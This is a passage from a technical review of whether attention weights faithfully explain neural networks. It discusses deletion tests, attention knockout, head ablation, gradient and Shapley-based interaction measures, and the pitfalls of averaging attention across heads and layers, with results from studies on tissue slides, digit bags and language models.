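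Chraki and colleagues also used bags of handwritten digits with known rules. In one task, a bag was positive if it contained two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. Their method raised the score for finding the supporting digits from 76.9 to 85.7, but it also raised the network's AUROC on the task itself from 85.7 to 94.1, so the map may have improved partly because the network had learned the rule better. In the other task, the label depended on whether the bag contained an 8, a 9, both or neither. Ordinary pooling already had an AUROC of 99.1, and the score for supporting digits stayed at 86.8. The method did improve the detection of digits that counted against the label, for which ordinary attention has no separate map.

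The comparison also included TransMIL, a network in which the tissue patches attend to each other. It was one of the best at detecting metastases, with an AUROC of 99.9, but its attention map scored only 28.2 against the marked tumour patches, compared with 93.2 for ordinary pooling. Adding the second attention layer raised the map's score to 32.6. The map probably scored low because self-attention mixes the patches before the final prediction, much as the LSTM mixed the words.

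## Removing elements from the input

The experiments with altered weights put a network into states it would not produce by itself. Researchers can instead leave the network unchanged and remove elements from its input, which is the test the first section used to define importance. If an attention map shows which elements matter, removing the most heavily weighted ones should change the output more than removing others.

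### The deletion test

A deletion test needs a score for every element, which can come from attention weights or any other explanation method. In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) adapted the test from image recognition to tissue slides, which they treated as sets of patches. They sorted a slide's patches by score, divided them into 100 groups and removed the groups one at a time, from the highest scores down. After each removal, they ran the network on the remaining patches. With a good ranking, the output falls early, so the area under the curve of output against patches removed is small.

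Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, added a second curve, made by removing the lowest-scoring patches first. On this curve, the output should stay high for as long as possible. The final score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, and a random ranking scores zero on average. The test needs no labels for individual patches.

The three-element example from the section on mathematics had weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 and values of 1, 1 and 11. I take the output for an empty set to be 0.

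| Order of removal | All three left | Two left | One left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weight first | 2.0 | 2.8 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Lowest weight first | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The attention weights score −3.9, which is worse than random, because the two heavily weighted elements lower the output. Ranking the elements by value instead reverses the two curves and scores +3.9.

### Sixty settings on tissue slides

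Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ran the test in 60 settings, covering every combination of ten datasets, two pretrained networks and three architectures. Four of the datasets were classification tasks: detecting metastases in lymph nodes, distinguishing two types of lung cancer, and predicting a viral infection (HPV) or a gene mutation from the appearance of a tumour. Two required predicting a number, either the activity of a gene or a score for defective DNA repair, and four required predicting survival. The pretrained networks, UNI2 and Virchow2, encoded the patches. The architectures that combined them were attention pooling, a transformer, and MambaMIL, which processes the patches as a sequence before pooling them by attention.

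In each setting they compared six explanation methods and a random ranking. They ranked all seven on every slide, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks.

| Method | Score for a patch | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Single-patch prediction | The network's output for a set containing only that patch | 1.8 |
| Relevance propagation | The patch's share of the output, traced backwards layer by layer | 2.1 |
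| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged as all patches grow from zero to their real values, times the patch | 2.8 |
| Gradient × input | The gradient at the real input, times the patch | 4.4 to 5.9 |
| Attention | The attention weight, or several layers of weights combined | 4.4 to 5.9 |
| Squared gradients | The size of the gradient, without its sign | 4.4 to 5.9 |

(The last three rows give the range for the group.) By the usual standards for effect sizes, the gap between the top three methods and the rest was large for both encoders and nearly all tasks and architectures. In several settings the attention maps did little better than the random ranking.

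In a network with attention pooling and a linear readout, single-patch prediction returns the patch's value, cₖ, because a patch on its own gets a weight of one. Relevance propagation treats the attention weights as constants and gives each patch its weight times its value, aₖcₖ. So one of the two best methods uses the attention weights, which do badly when used without the values. Serrano and Smith found a similar pattern when they ranked hidden states.

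Single-patch prediction was the best method for attention pooling and MambaMIL, but relevance propagation was consistently better for transformers. This makes sense because a patch in a transformer can contribute through its effect on other patches.

A transformer has many attention matrices, so the researchers had to combine them into one map. They used attention rollout, which first averages the heads in each layer and then averages the result with the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) to represent the skip connection. It then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers and takes the row for the class token, the extra element from which the network makes its prediction. Rollout ignores the value vectors and assumes that the skip connection always carries exactly half of the content. The poor results for transformers therefore apply only to rollout, and another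 way of combining the same matrices might do better. Attention pooling has only one set of weights, so the method of combining matrices can't explain its poor results.

### Where attention did better

Attention compared better with the other methods in classification than in the other tasks, especially in detecting metastases. With attention pooling, its scores on that task did not differ significantly from those of integrated gradients, gradient × input or squared gradients. With MambaMIL, it matched integrated gradients and squared gradients.

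The 2024 study was also kinder to attention. It used only the curve that removes the top patches first, so lower figures are better. These are its results for the transformer:

| Method | Metastasis | Lung cancer subtype | HPV | Lung cancer mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Attention rollout | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Single-patch prediction | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
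| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

Attention beat integrated gradients on all four datasets and single-patch prediction on one. Hense and colleagues conclude that attention was unfaithful outside metastasis detection, which seems too harsh for the mutation task, where attention scored 0.64 and a random order scored 0.94. In a second study two years later, integrated gradients ranked well above attention. That study used different patch encoders and added the second curve, and it's not clear which change reversed the ranking. In both studies, attention did poorly compared with relevance propagation, and I would trust that result more than the exact order of the other methods.

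Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also checked the maps without deleting anything. They trained transformers to predict a gene's total activity in small regions of breast tumours, then compared each map with measurements of where the gene was active. For the gene FASN, the maps from single-patch prediction, relevance propagation and integrated gradients correlated with the measurements at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of four slides. The correlations for attention maps were consistently lower. The sample included only four patients, and the target was a sum over patches, which suits methods that score each patch separately.

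### Evidence for and against

An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether a patch counts for or against a prediction. When a network predicted the score for defective DNA repair, its attention map highlighted roughly the same tissue as the better methods did, but it did not show which parts raised the prediction above the clinical cut-off and which lowered it.

Hense and colleagues had isolated this problem with bags of 30 handwritten digits. In two of their tasks, which Chraki and colleagues later borrowed, the label depends on the presence of 8s and 9s or on a pair of consecutive digits. The third task counts 4, 6 and 8 as positive and 5, 7 and 9 as negative, and the label indicates whether the bag contains more distinct positive digits than negative ones. A good explanation should give the highest scores to digits that support the label and the lowest to digits that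 oppose it. The measure averages how well an explanation does at each, and a perfect score is 1. Each table cell lists the score for attention pooling first and the transformer second.

| Method | 8s and 9s | Positive and negative | Consecutive pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Single-patch prediction | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.77 |
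| Integrated gradients | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.72 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.77 / 0.81 |

Attention was barely better than random when the bag contained evidence on both sides, although the networks classified bags with an AUROC of 97% to 98%. Figures from Chraki and colleagues suggest that this is mostly because attention weights don't show whether an input supports or opposes a classification. On the task with 8s and 9s, the weights from attention pooling scored 86.8% for finding supporting digits, but only 53.1% when the measure also included opposing digits.

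Single-patch prediction doesn't account for how patches depend on each other. A 4 supports the label "contains a consecutive pair" only if the bag also contains a 3, but the method gives the 4 the same score either way. All the methods did worse on this task than on the other two, except for attention, which had already done poorly on those.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) measures sign errors directly. Its test perturbs the input with the largest explanation weight and checks whether the network's confidence moves in the direction that the weight's sign implies. A positive weight on an input that lowers the network's confidence in its prediction is a violation. For instance, in a review that the network classifies as negative, raw attention gives positive weights to both "good service" and "horrible garbage".

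| Explanation | Restaurant and business reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

The paper concludes that an explanation must be able to show sign, meaning whether an input supports or opposes the prediction. Its own results complicate this a little, because multiplying attention weights by only the size of the gradient helped at least as much as multiplying by only the sign, even though it leaves every score positive. Presumably the size moves a more influential input to the top of the ranking, and the most influential inputs usually support the prediction. Attention weights therefore seem to have two separate faults: they omit the sign, and they often rank the wrong element first.

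Deletion scores can hide such errors. Raw attention had violation rates of about 40% on two of the image-and-text models, yet did well on some of the ordinary deletion tests. Those tests remove a large share of the inputs, so a mistake about the top input hardly affects the total score.

### A fairer comparison for attention

The missing sign makes it hard to interpret the benchmark on tissue slides. The other methods start from a particular output, such as the score for one class, while an attention map is the same for every class. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tried to separate the effect of this limitation from the quality of the map. Their network classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging each method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients.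 The figures are areas under the top-first deletion curve, so lower is better.

| Method | For one class | Averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Attention in the last layer | n/a | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | n/a | 0.413 |

Attention looks poor against the best class-specific methods but is close to the top among class-agnostic ones. Its high rank may be partly because averaging made the other methods perform worse. Grad-CAM ended up close to random, and Poolpol and colleagues do not claim that their averaging method is the best. The study also covers only one task and a network with 57% accuracy. Still, much of the gap between attention and class-specific methods in such benchmarks may arise because those methods are given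 the class to explain.

*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* makes no such comparison, but its results fit this account fairly well. Squared gradients, which also lack a sign, ranked low too. Attention did best at detecting metastases, where I would expect most patches to be either evidence of tumour or irrelevant. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for photographs. On ImageNet, a collection with many classes, attention rollout scored 0.27 on the two-curve test and relevance propagation 0.34. On a two-class version of another collection, they scored 0.15 and 0.40.

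### Does a set tolerate removal?

An image can't have holes in it, so researchers usually cover the patches they want to remove. Poolpol and colleagues found that the method of removal greatly affects the results. When they replaced patches with black, all the class-specific methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 (lower is better), and a random order scored 0.355. The black patches seem to have disrupted the network's output wherever they were. When the researchers instead blocked the patches in the attention computation, so that no other patch could attend to them, the best methods scored 0.336 and a random order scored 0.512. HiResCAM went from slightly worse than random to clearly better.

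Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that sets avoid this problem. Their networks already handle sets of different sizes, so leaving out a patch does not create an unusual input. For a network that takes sets, leaving an element out has the same effect as blocking it in the attention computation, and it is surely better than painting it black.

A set of ordinary size can still have a very unusual composition. The networks were trained on 2,048 patches sampled from each slide, which would roughly preserve the slide's mixture of tissue. Deleting patches by score removes one kind of tissue first, so halfway through, the remaining patches may contain no tumour or only tumour. A slide with no tumour is plausible, but one that is all tumour is probably unlike anything in the training data.

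The remaining weights also grow, as the removal formula shows, and they grow fastest when the patches with the most attention are removed first. The curve for attention therefore depends heavily on what the network predicts from patches that normally receive almost no weight.

The small sets at the end of a deletion curve can also be misleading. Hense and colleagues describe a head and neck tumour for which the network's HPV score was close to 0. When the network was given any single patch from this tumour, it returned a score between 0.95 and 0.97. Either the patches interact strongly or the network's output for a single patch means very little, and they suspect the latter for this task. Single-patch prediction relies entirely on one-patch sets, and every deletion curve ends with sets nearly as small.

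Redundancy is a problem for removal tests even if the network works well on the smaller set. *CanopyFormer* (2026) trained a network to attend to forest in satellite images. Replacing the most attended quarter of the patches with a plain colour or a blurred copy lowered its score by 12.1%, while replacing a random quarter lowered it by 33.0%. The paper suggests, but did not test, that the attention covered the interior of the forest, where neighbouring patches support the same prediction. If so, the highlighted patches were relevant, but the network could use others instead. A tumour that fills thousands of patches could produce the same result.

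### Importance without dependence

If removing a group of patches sharply degrades the output, and removing other groups of the same size does not, that is good evidence that the network needed something in the group. But it doesn't show which patches in the group the network used together.

Take the bags of Haab and colleagues again, with 75 cells of each of two cooperating kinds and 100 irrelevant cells. Suppose a network applies the rule exactly and outputs 1 as long as at least one cell of each kind is present. One map gives the same high score to both kinds. Another gives a high score to the first kind and misses the second completely. If we break ties at random, the deletion test works out like this:

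| Map | Share removed before the output drops, top first | Share removed before the output drops, bottom first | Two-curve score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds both kinds | 59% | 99% | 0.40 |
| Finds only the first kind | 30% | 69% | 0.39 |

The two-curve score is almost the same for a map that shows the whole rule and a map that shows half of it. The second map would score higher on the older test, which uses only the top-first curve, because removing all the cells of one kind is the quickest way to break the rule.

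Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues acknowledge that their methods and their test capture only the contributions of individual patches, and they propose extending both to interactions. The method with the best mean rank in their benchmark scores each patch by giving the network one patch at a time, so a method can get a good deletion score without measuring interactions.

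## Testing one pair at a time

To test whether a network uses two elements together, researchers have to intervene on the pair. They can cut the connection through which one element attends to the other, or switch off an attention head that links them. They can also ignore the attention weights and compare the network's outputs after removing each element separately and after removing both.

### Cutting a connection

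The usual way to stop element i from attending to element j is to set the score sᵢⱼ to minus infinity before the softmax. The weight then becomes exactly zero, and the softmax rescales the other weights in the row to sum to one. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) gives this formula for all heads of a layer at once and credits the method, attention knockout, to Geva and colleagues. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) uses the same method to block all the image patches that belong to one class of object.

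Because of the rescaling, a cut also hands the blocked weight to the other elements. *WISH* (2026) works out both effects together. Let gⱼ be the slope of the output with respect to the weight on j, and let ḡ be the average slope, weighted by attention. If R is the group of blocked elements, the cut lowers the output by approximately

Σ aᵢⱼ (gⱼ − ḡ) / (1 − Σ aᵢⱼ), with both sums running over all j in R

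When only one element is blocked, this simplifies to the element's weight times the difference between its slope and the average slope of the others. The formula is the same as the one for removal in attention pooling, with slopes in place of values, so cutting a connection to an element that contributes nothing can still change the output.

Setting the weight to zero after the softmax would leave the other weights unchanged, but it would also shrink the average, which Serrano and Smith avoided by rescaling. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tries to keep the model in a normal range by leaving in place each token's attention to itself and to the first token of the text, which is often an attention sink. Much of the freed weight should then go to that first token, which has little content.

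Content from j can also reach i through a third element. In a network with two attention layers and 250 elements, there are 250 routes from j to i, one for each element that could hold the content between the layers. Cutting the direct connection in both layers closes two of them. To close them all, we would have to stop every other element from attending to j, which is nearly the same as removing j. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) blocks connections in two layers at once to limit such indirect flow.

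The choice of layers can even change the sign of the result. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) cut the connections from the worked examples in a prompt to the position that produces the answer, five layers at a time. In one model, the examples helped in some layers and hurt in others.

### One connection in layer 22

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found a case where a single connection carried nearly all of an effect. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At layer 12, they flipped the model's internal representation of the current bit without changing the visible text. They then checked whether the next bit followed from the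 flipped value or the original one.

Their score is the share of cases that followed the flipped value minus the share that followed the original. It started at 0.595, or about 80% against 20%. They disabled 38 components one at a time, including attention connections in layers 12 to 27. Cutting one connection in layer 22, from the position that predicts the next bit to the position of the current bit, lowered the score to 0.035, close to an even split. Restoring that connection's contribution brought the score back to 0.595. A matched control cut, to the part of the state that doesn't depend on order, left it at 0.59. On a second sample, cutting the layer 22 connection lowered the score from 0.525 to −0.050.

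The control and the restoration make this much stronger evidence than a large attention weight. However, Shih and colleagues also report that the model's predictions were still 82% correct when nobody had flipped the bit. The connection therefore carried the flipped value, but the model presumably has other ways to work out the next bit, such as from the moves.

In a related task with a different rule for combining moves, the same connection was again the strongest candidate, but cutting it removed only 24% of the effect. Cutting four connections together removed 68.7%, more than the sum of their separate effects. Some of these connections can evidently compensate for the loss of others, so cutting one at a time will underestimate the effect of each.

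### A shortcut spread over several layers

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, cut whole groups of connections in Laya, a transformer that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token from which the network computes the option's score. Khan and colleagues moved the names to the wrong descriptions and counted how often a fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name. They then blocked some of the markers' connections in all heads.

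| Connections cut from each marker | Layers | Chose by name | Correct with original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 67% | 90% |
| To the option's own name | 12–15 | 57% | 91% |
| To the option's own name | 14–17 | 16% | 90% |
| To the option's own name | All 28 | 4% | 91% |
| To the option's own description | 14–17 | 86% | 88% |
| To the question | 14–17 | 67% | 91% |
| To the text | All 28 | 64% | 90% |

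The shortcut runs from names to markers in the middle of the network. Cutting these connections in layer 16 alone had an effect of 41 percentage points, the largest of any single layer but smaller than the effect of cutting them in the four layers together. Khan and colleagues also blocked the descriptions from attending to the names, to test whether information from the names reached the markers through the descriptions. This hardly changed the shortcut.

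The last row of the table shows how attention maps can mislead. In the final layer, about a third of the markers' attention went to the text, but cutting those connections in all 28 layers didn't change accuracy. The network can't answer questions about a text without access to it, so the content must have reached the markers by another route. It could have passed through other tokens, or through the two attention layers that follow these 28.

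Khan and colleagues also tested a version of Laya that they had trained with randomised names. It chose by name only 11% of the time, and cutting the name connections lowered this to 5%. When they cut the description connections instead, it chose by name more than half the time. The name connections were still active, but the description connections had been outweighing them, so cutting only the name connections made them look almost unused.

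### Switching off whole heads

Removing a head disables its connections between all pairs at once. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) replaced each head's output with zeros in trained networks. In a translation model with 96 encoder heads, only eight removals significantly changed translation quality, and half of those improved it. They could also reduce any single layer of BERT to one head without a significant loss.

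Removing many heads together hurt performance more than removing one at a time. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance fell sharply. When they kept only one head in the last layer that connects the translation to the source text, the BLEU score fell 13.6 points from 36.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from another translation model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. But they continued training the encoder as they removed heads, so the remaining heads could take over some functions of the removed ones. Their result therefore shows that a network with ten encoder heads can do the task, but not whether the original network used the other 38. The heads that lasted longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking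 a verb to its object.

The result also depends on what replaces a head's output. Zeros remove everything the head contributes, including any constant part that later layers depend on, while the head's average output preserves that part. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that replacing heads with their averages often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, and uses zeros as a deliberately aggressive test.

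Removing whole heads is also an imprecise way to study pairs, because a head that links names to markers may have other functions. When Khan and colleagues removed the 40 heads that most favoured the name, the rate of choosing by name on the two held-out sets of options fell from 75% to 41%, but accuracy with the original names also fell, from 90% to 75%. Cutting the name connections in layers 14 to 17 had lowered the rate to 19% with almost no loss of accuracy.

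### When other parts compensate

Removing an active head may have little effect because other parts of the network change their output when it is gone. Suppose head A raises the output by 5 and head B, which depends on A's contribution, lowers it by 3, so the output is 2. If we remove A, B no longer lowers the output, which becomes 0. The removal changes the output by only 2, although A was contributing 5.

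Researchers have observed such compensation repeatedly and often described it as self-repair, as if backup parts switched on after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the opposing parts were active all along. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they turned it down in steps and measured the contribution E of 81 later parts of the networks. Most followed a straight line,

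E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 in the normal network, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A part that switched on only after damage would give a flat line followed by a bend. Of the 81 parts, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, as with head B. In GPT-2, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the line, and all seven opposed the signal.

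Ahmad and colleagues picked most of these parts because they promote or suppress words for true and false, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But the result helps to explain why removing a head might change nothing. Another part may cancel the head's effect or do the same job, and one would have to rule out both to show that the head is unused.

### Scoring connections with gradients

Cutting every connection separately is expensive. With 250 elements, a single head has 62,500 connections. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, used gradients to score all of them together. Let A be all the attention weights in one layer and F(αA) the network's output after multiplying them by α. The score of a connection is

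aᵢⱼ ∫ ∂F(αA)/∂aᵢⱼ dα, with α running from 0 to 1

This is the integrated-gradients method from the previous section, applied to attention weights instead of inputs. Twenty steps between 0 and 1 gave a good enough approximation, and running it on a 128-token text with BERT took about a second.

In one example, BERT classified two sentences as contradictory. In one head, the connections to the separator token had large attention weights but very low scores, while the connections between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other had the highest scores. The scores also identified important heads better than attention weights did. Removing the two highest-scoring heads in each layer reduced accuracy sharply, while choosing heads by their average attention weight had a weaker effect.

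Hao and colleagues also turned high-scoring connections into word patterns and inserted them into new examples. With one pattern inserted, BERT's accuracy at recognising that one sentence follows from another fell from 82.87% to 0.8%. BERT evidently depended on those words, but not necessarily as a pair.

The method shrinks all the weights together and never moves weight from one element to another, so its scores can disagree with the effect of a cut. In the earlier pooling example, with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 and values of 1, 1 and 11, the scores are 0.45, 0.45 and 1.10. The third element correctly scores highest, but the other two get positive scores even though removing either of them raises the output. Similarly, a separator token with a value of zero gets a score of zero, however much the output would change if its weight went to other tokens.

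### Measuring interactions without attention weights

Cutting connections or taking gradients on them tests how information moves within the network. To find out whether two elements interact, we can ignore the attention weights and compare the network's outputs. Let Δᵢⱼ(T) be the four-term difference from the first section, computed for a set that contains only i, j and some group T of the other elements.

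Dhamdhere and colleagues compare two ways of averaging this over all possible groups. For n elements and groups of size t,

Shapley interaction index = Σ Δᵢⱼ(T) · t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!

Shapley–Taylor index = (2/n) Σ Δᵢⱼ(T) / C(n − 1, t)

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t elements from n − 1. The Shapley interaction index gives every group size the same total weight, while the Shapley–Taylor index gives more to small groups. The Shapley–Taylor values of all pairs, added to the effect of each element on its own, also sum exactly to the network's output minus its output for an empty set.

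Averaging helps with the bags of Haab and colleagues, where every four-term difference in the full bag is zero. With 75 cells of each cooperating kind and 100 irrelevant ones, the averages work out as follows for a network that applies the rule exactly:

| Pair | Difference in the full bag | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell of each kind | 0 | +0.0067 | +0.0133 |
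| Two cells of the same kind | 0 | −0.0068 | −0.0133 |
| Any pair with an irrelevant cell | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both indices correctly show that cells of different kinds work together and that cells of the same kind are redundant. But the values are tiny because the effect is spread over thousands of pairs.

They also require a lot of computation. Calculating the four-term differences in the full set for all pairs takes 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 runs of the network, or 31,376 runs for 250 elements. Calculating either average exactly takes 2ⁿ runs, which is infeasible for a set that size. One can estimate the Shapley–Taylor index by adding the elements in random orders, but each order again takes 31,376 runs, and for a given pair of cells in the example, only about one order in 75 gives a nonzero result.

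To save runs, Dhamdhere and colleagues sometimes measure interactions only among the elements with the largest individual scores. This can miss elements that cancel each other out. If the label is positive when exactly one of two kinds of cell is present, and the bag holds one cell of each kind, both cells have an individual Shapley value of zero.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, avoid a separate run for each pair by using second derivatives. Integrated gradients gives each input feature a score, and this score is itself a function of the input, so they apply the method to it a second time. For two different features, the result is

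Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

where x′ is a baseline input, such as all zeros, and α and β both run from 0 to 1. Summed over all i and j, including i = j, these values equal f(x) − f(x′).

The second derivatives are zero in networks built from ReLU units, because each unit computes max(0, x), which consists of straight pieces. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation after training. In a test with 500 features and 1,000 inputs, they estimated that computing even a rough Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours. As the number of features grew, their method came to need less computation than competing methods.

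One example is the sentence "this movie was not bad". A transformer correctly classified it as positive and showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network classified it as negative, with negative interactions for pairs such as "movie" and "bad".

The values can understate an interaction. For f = x₁x₂ and a baseline of zero, the whole output comes from the interaction, but the formula assigns only half of it to the pair (a quarter each to Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁). The other half goes to the terms that Janizek and colleagues interpret as the features' separate effects. In a set network, shrinking a cell's measurements to zero also doesn't remove the cell, because the softmax still gives it a weight.

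### Fewer runs for larger inputs

More recent methods save runs by assuming that few interactions matter. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that the vast majority of interactions in language models were close to zero. It explains that if only K interactions are not close to zero, the sparse Möbius transform can find them with work on the order of nK log n instead of 2ⁿ. *SPEX* (2025) uses sparsity to find interactions in long inputs, and *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that SPEX can handle about 1,000 features. ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs further by fitting a small model that approximates the large one around a particular input.

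Sets with many interchangeable elements can violate the assumption. The Möbius transform gives each group of elements a term for whatever its smaller subgroups don't explain. Under the rule about two kinds of cell, this term is non-zero for every group that contains at least one cell of each kind and no irrelevant cells. With 75 cells of each kind, there are about 10⁴⁵ such groups. But if we treat each kind as a single unit, only one term is non-zero.

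### Rules about groups of tissue patches

In *Symb-xMIL*, Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) use this kind of grouping to study how networks combine evidence from a tissue slide. They label each patch by tissue type, run the network on every combination of types, and compare the outputs with logical rules. A rule such as "A and B" is 1 for combinations that contain both types and 0 for the rest. The rule's alignment score is the correlation between its values and the network's outputs. With three types, there are only eight combinations to run, regardless of how many patches the slide has.

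They first tested this on bags of handwritten digits, using the self-attention network TransMIL. The three groups were 4s, 7s and all other digits. Out of 39 possible rules, the correct one had the highest average alignment in each task:

| True rule | Alignment of true rule | Next best rule | Its alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 0.951 | 4 and (7 or another digit) | 0.761 |
| 4 or 7 | 0.992 | 4 or no other digits | 0.675 |
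| If 4, then 7 | 0.967 | 7 | 0.779 |

The runners-up's high scores are not a concern, because similar rules overlap. A network that followed "4 and 7" perfectly would still score about 0.75 on the second-place rule.

Luo and colleagues then examined TransMIL networks that detected breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes with an AUROC of 0.995. They divided the patches into tumour, normal and mixed. For the largest group of slides, the best rule was "mixed or tumour", as it should be. But in one group it was "normal or mixed", which suggests that the networks treated some normal tissue as evidence of cancer. To check, the researchers inserted normal patches from these slides into 25 healthy slides, and the prediction changed to cancer in 21 of them.

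A second application is less convincing. Luo and colleagues grouped head and neck tumours by the rules a network seemed to follow when predicting HPV infection. These groups separated patients by survival slightly better than infection status did, but random groups with the same mix of infected and uninfected patients did comparably well about 9% of the time.

The method depends on the tissue labels, and it can't detect interactions between patches with the same label. It also assumes that the network still works properly when whole tissue types are missing. Hense and colleagues' odd single-patch HPV predictions give some reason to doubt this.

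### Comparing attention with measured effects

Few studies correlate attention weights with the measured effects of a connection or a pair. Khan and colleagues come closest. For each window of four layers, they compared the average attention from markers to names with the effect of cutting those connections, and found a rank correlation of 0.73. With only 13 overlapping windows, this is suggestive at best. Across the 448 individual heads, the correlation between attention to names and the effect of removing the head was 0.01. Attention weights were therefore a fair guide to which layers to examine, but no help in choosing a head. The low correlation for heads may be partly due to the method, since removing a head also removes everything else it does.

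*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a transformer for tables of data, where attention runs between groups of columns. Two heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large effect when removed. Voita and colleagues found somewhat better agreement in their translation models between a head's largest weights and its estimated relevance to the output. The exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which attended to rare words and had a low average maximum weight.

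*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) compared interactions between words with grammar rather than with attention weights. It found that in language models trained to fill in hidden words, pairs of words interacted more strongly when they were close in the grammar of the sentence, even after accounting for their distance in the text. Models that predict the next word did not show this pattern.

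No one seems to have directly compared attention weights with four-term interactions, although the computation is feasible for small sets. With 20 elements, measuring every pair in the full set takes 211 runs per input, and computing the exact Shapley indices takes about a million.

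## What is lost when attention is averaged

A network with eight heads in each of three layers produces 24 attention matrices for every input, which is far too many to inspect by eye across thousands of inputs. Researchers who want a single map of interactions therefore often take a plain average. For H heads and L layers,

āᵢⱼ = (1 / HL) Σ aᵢⱼ, with the sum running over all heads and layers

Researchers may then average the attention weights again over many inputs and treat the largest entries as interactions. Each average discards information, some of which matters a great deal for deciding which elements depend on each other.

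### Heads with different value vectors

The average of the weights would describe a layer correctly only if all its heads shared the same value and output matrices.

Suppose that in head A, element i gives a weight of 0.9 to j and 0.1 to k, and that in head B these weights are reversed. Averaged over the two heads, j and k each have a weight of 0.5. Suppose also that head A moves the output by 0.1 per unit of weight and head B by 10. Then j contributes 1.09 in total and k contributes 9.01, although the averaged map shows them as equal. Heads can also cancel each other out. If both heads give j a weight of 0.8 but push the output in opposite directions by the same amount, j contributes nothing in total, but its average weight is still 0.8.

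A plain average also counts every head equally, including any that do nothing useful. Rao and colleagues found a head in which a large weight could be evidence against a contact, but an average would count that weight as evidence for one. If only one head in 24 links two elements, a weight of 1 in that head adds only about 0.04 to the average.

### Layers in the wrong order

After the first layer, each position holds a mixture of elements, so a large weight on position j in the second layer may bring in content from somewhere else. A network with three elements, two layers and one head per layer is enough to show the problem. Each element gives all its weight to one position:

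| Element | Attends to in layer 1 | Attends to in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| i | i | j |
| j | k | j |
| k | k | k |

On average, i gives a weight of 0.5 to itself, 0.5 to j and 0 to k. To see what i really ends up with, leave out the skip connections for now and follow the content. In layer 1, position j takes in the content of k and loses its own. In layer 2, i copies position j, which now holds k. The final representation of i therefore comes entirely from k, the one element with an average weight of zero. (Element j could still have an influence by affecting the weights, which this example holds fixed.)

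If we swap the two layers, the average stays the same, but i now copies j before j has taken in anything from k, so i ends up with j's content. The two networks have the same averaged map but different dependencies, so no rule for inferring dependencies from that map can be right about both.

Skip connections reduce the error but don't remove it. If every head copies content unchanged, then with the layers in their original order, i ends up with two copies of itself and one each of j and k. With the layers swapped, it ends up with two copies of itself, two of j and none of k. Multiplying the matrices in order, as attention rollout does, would at least distinguish these cases.

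### Attention sinks

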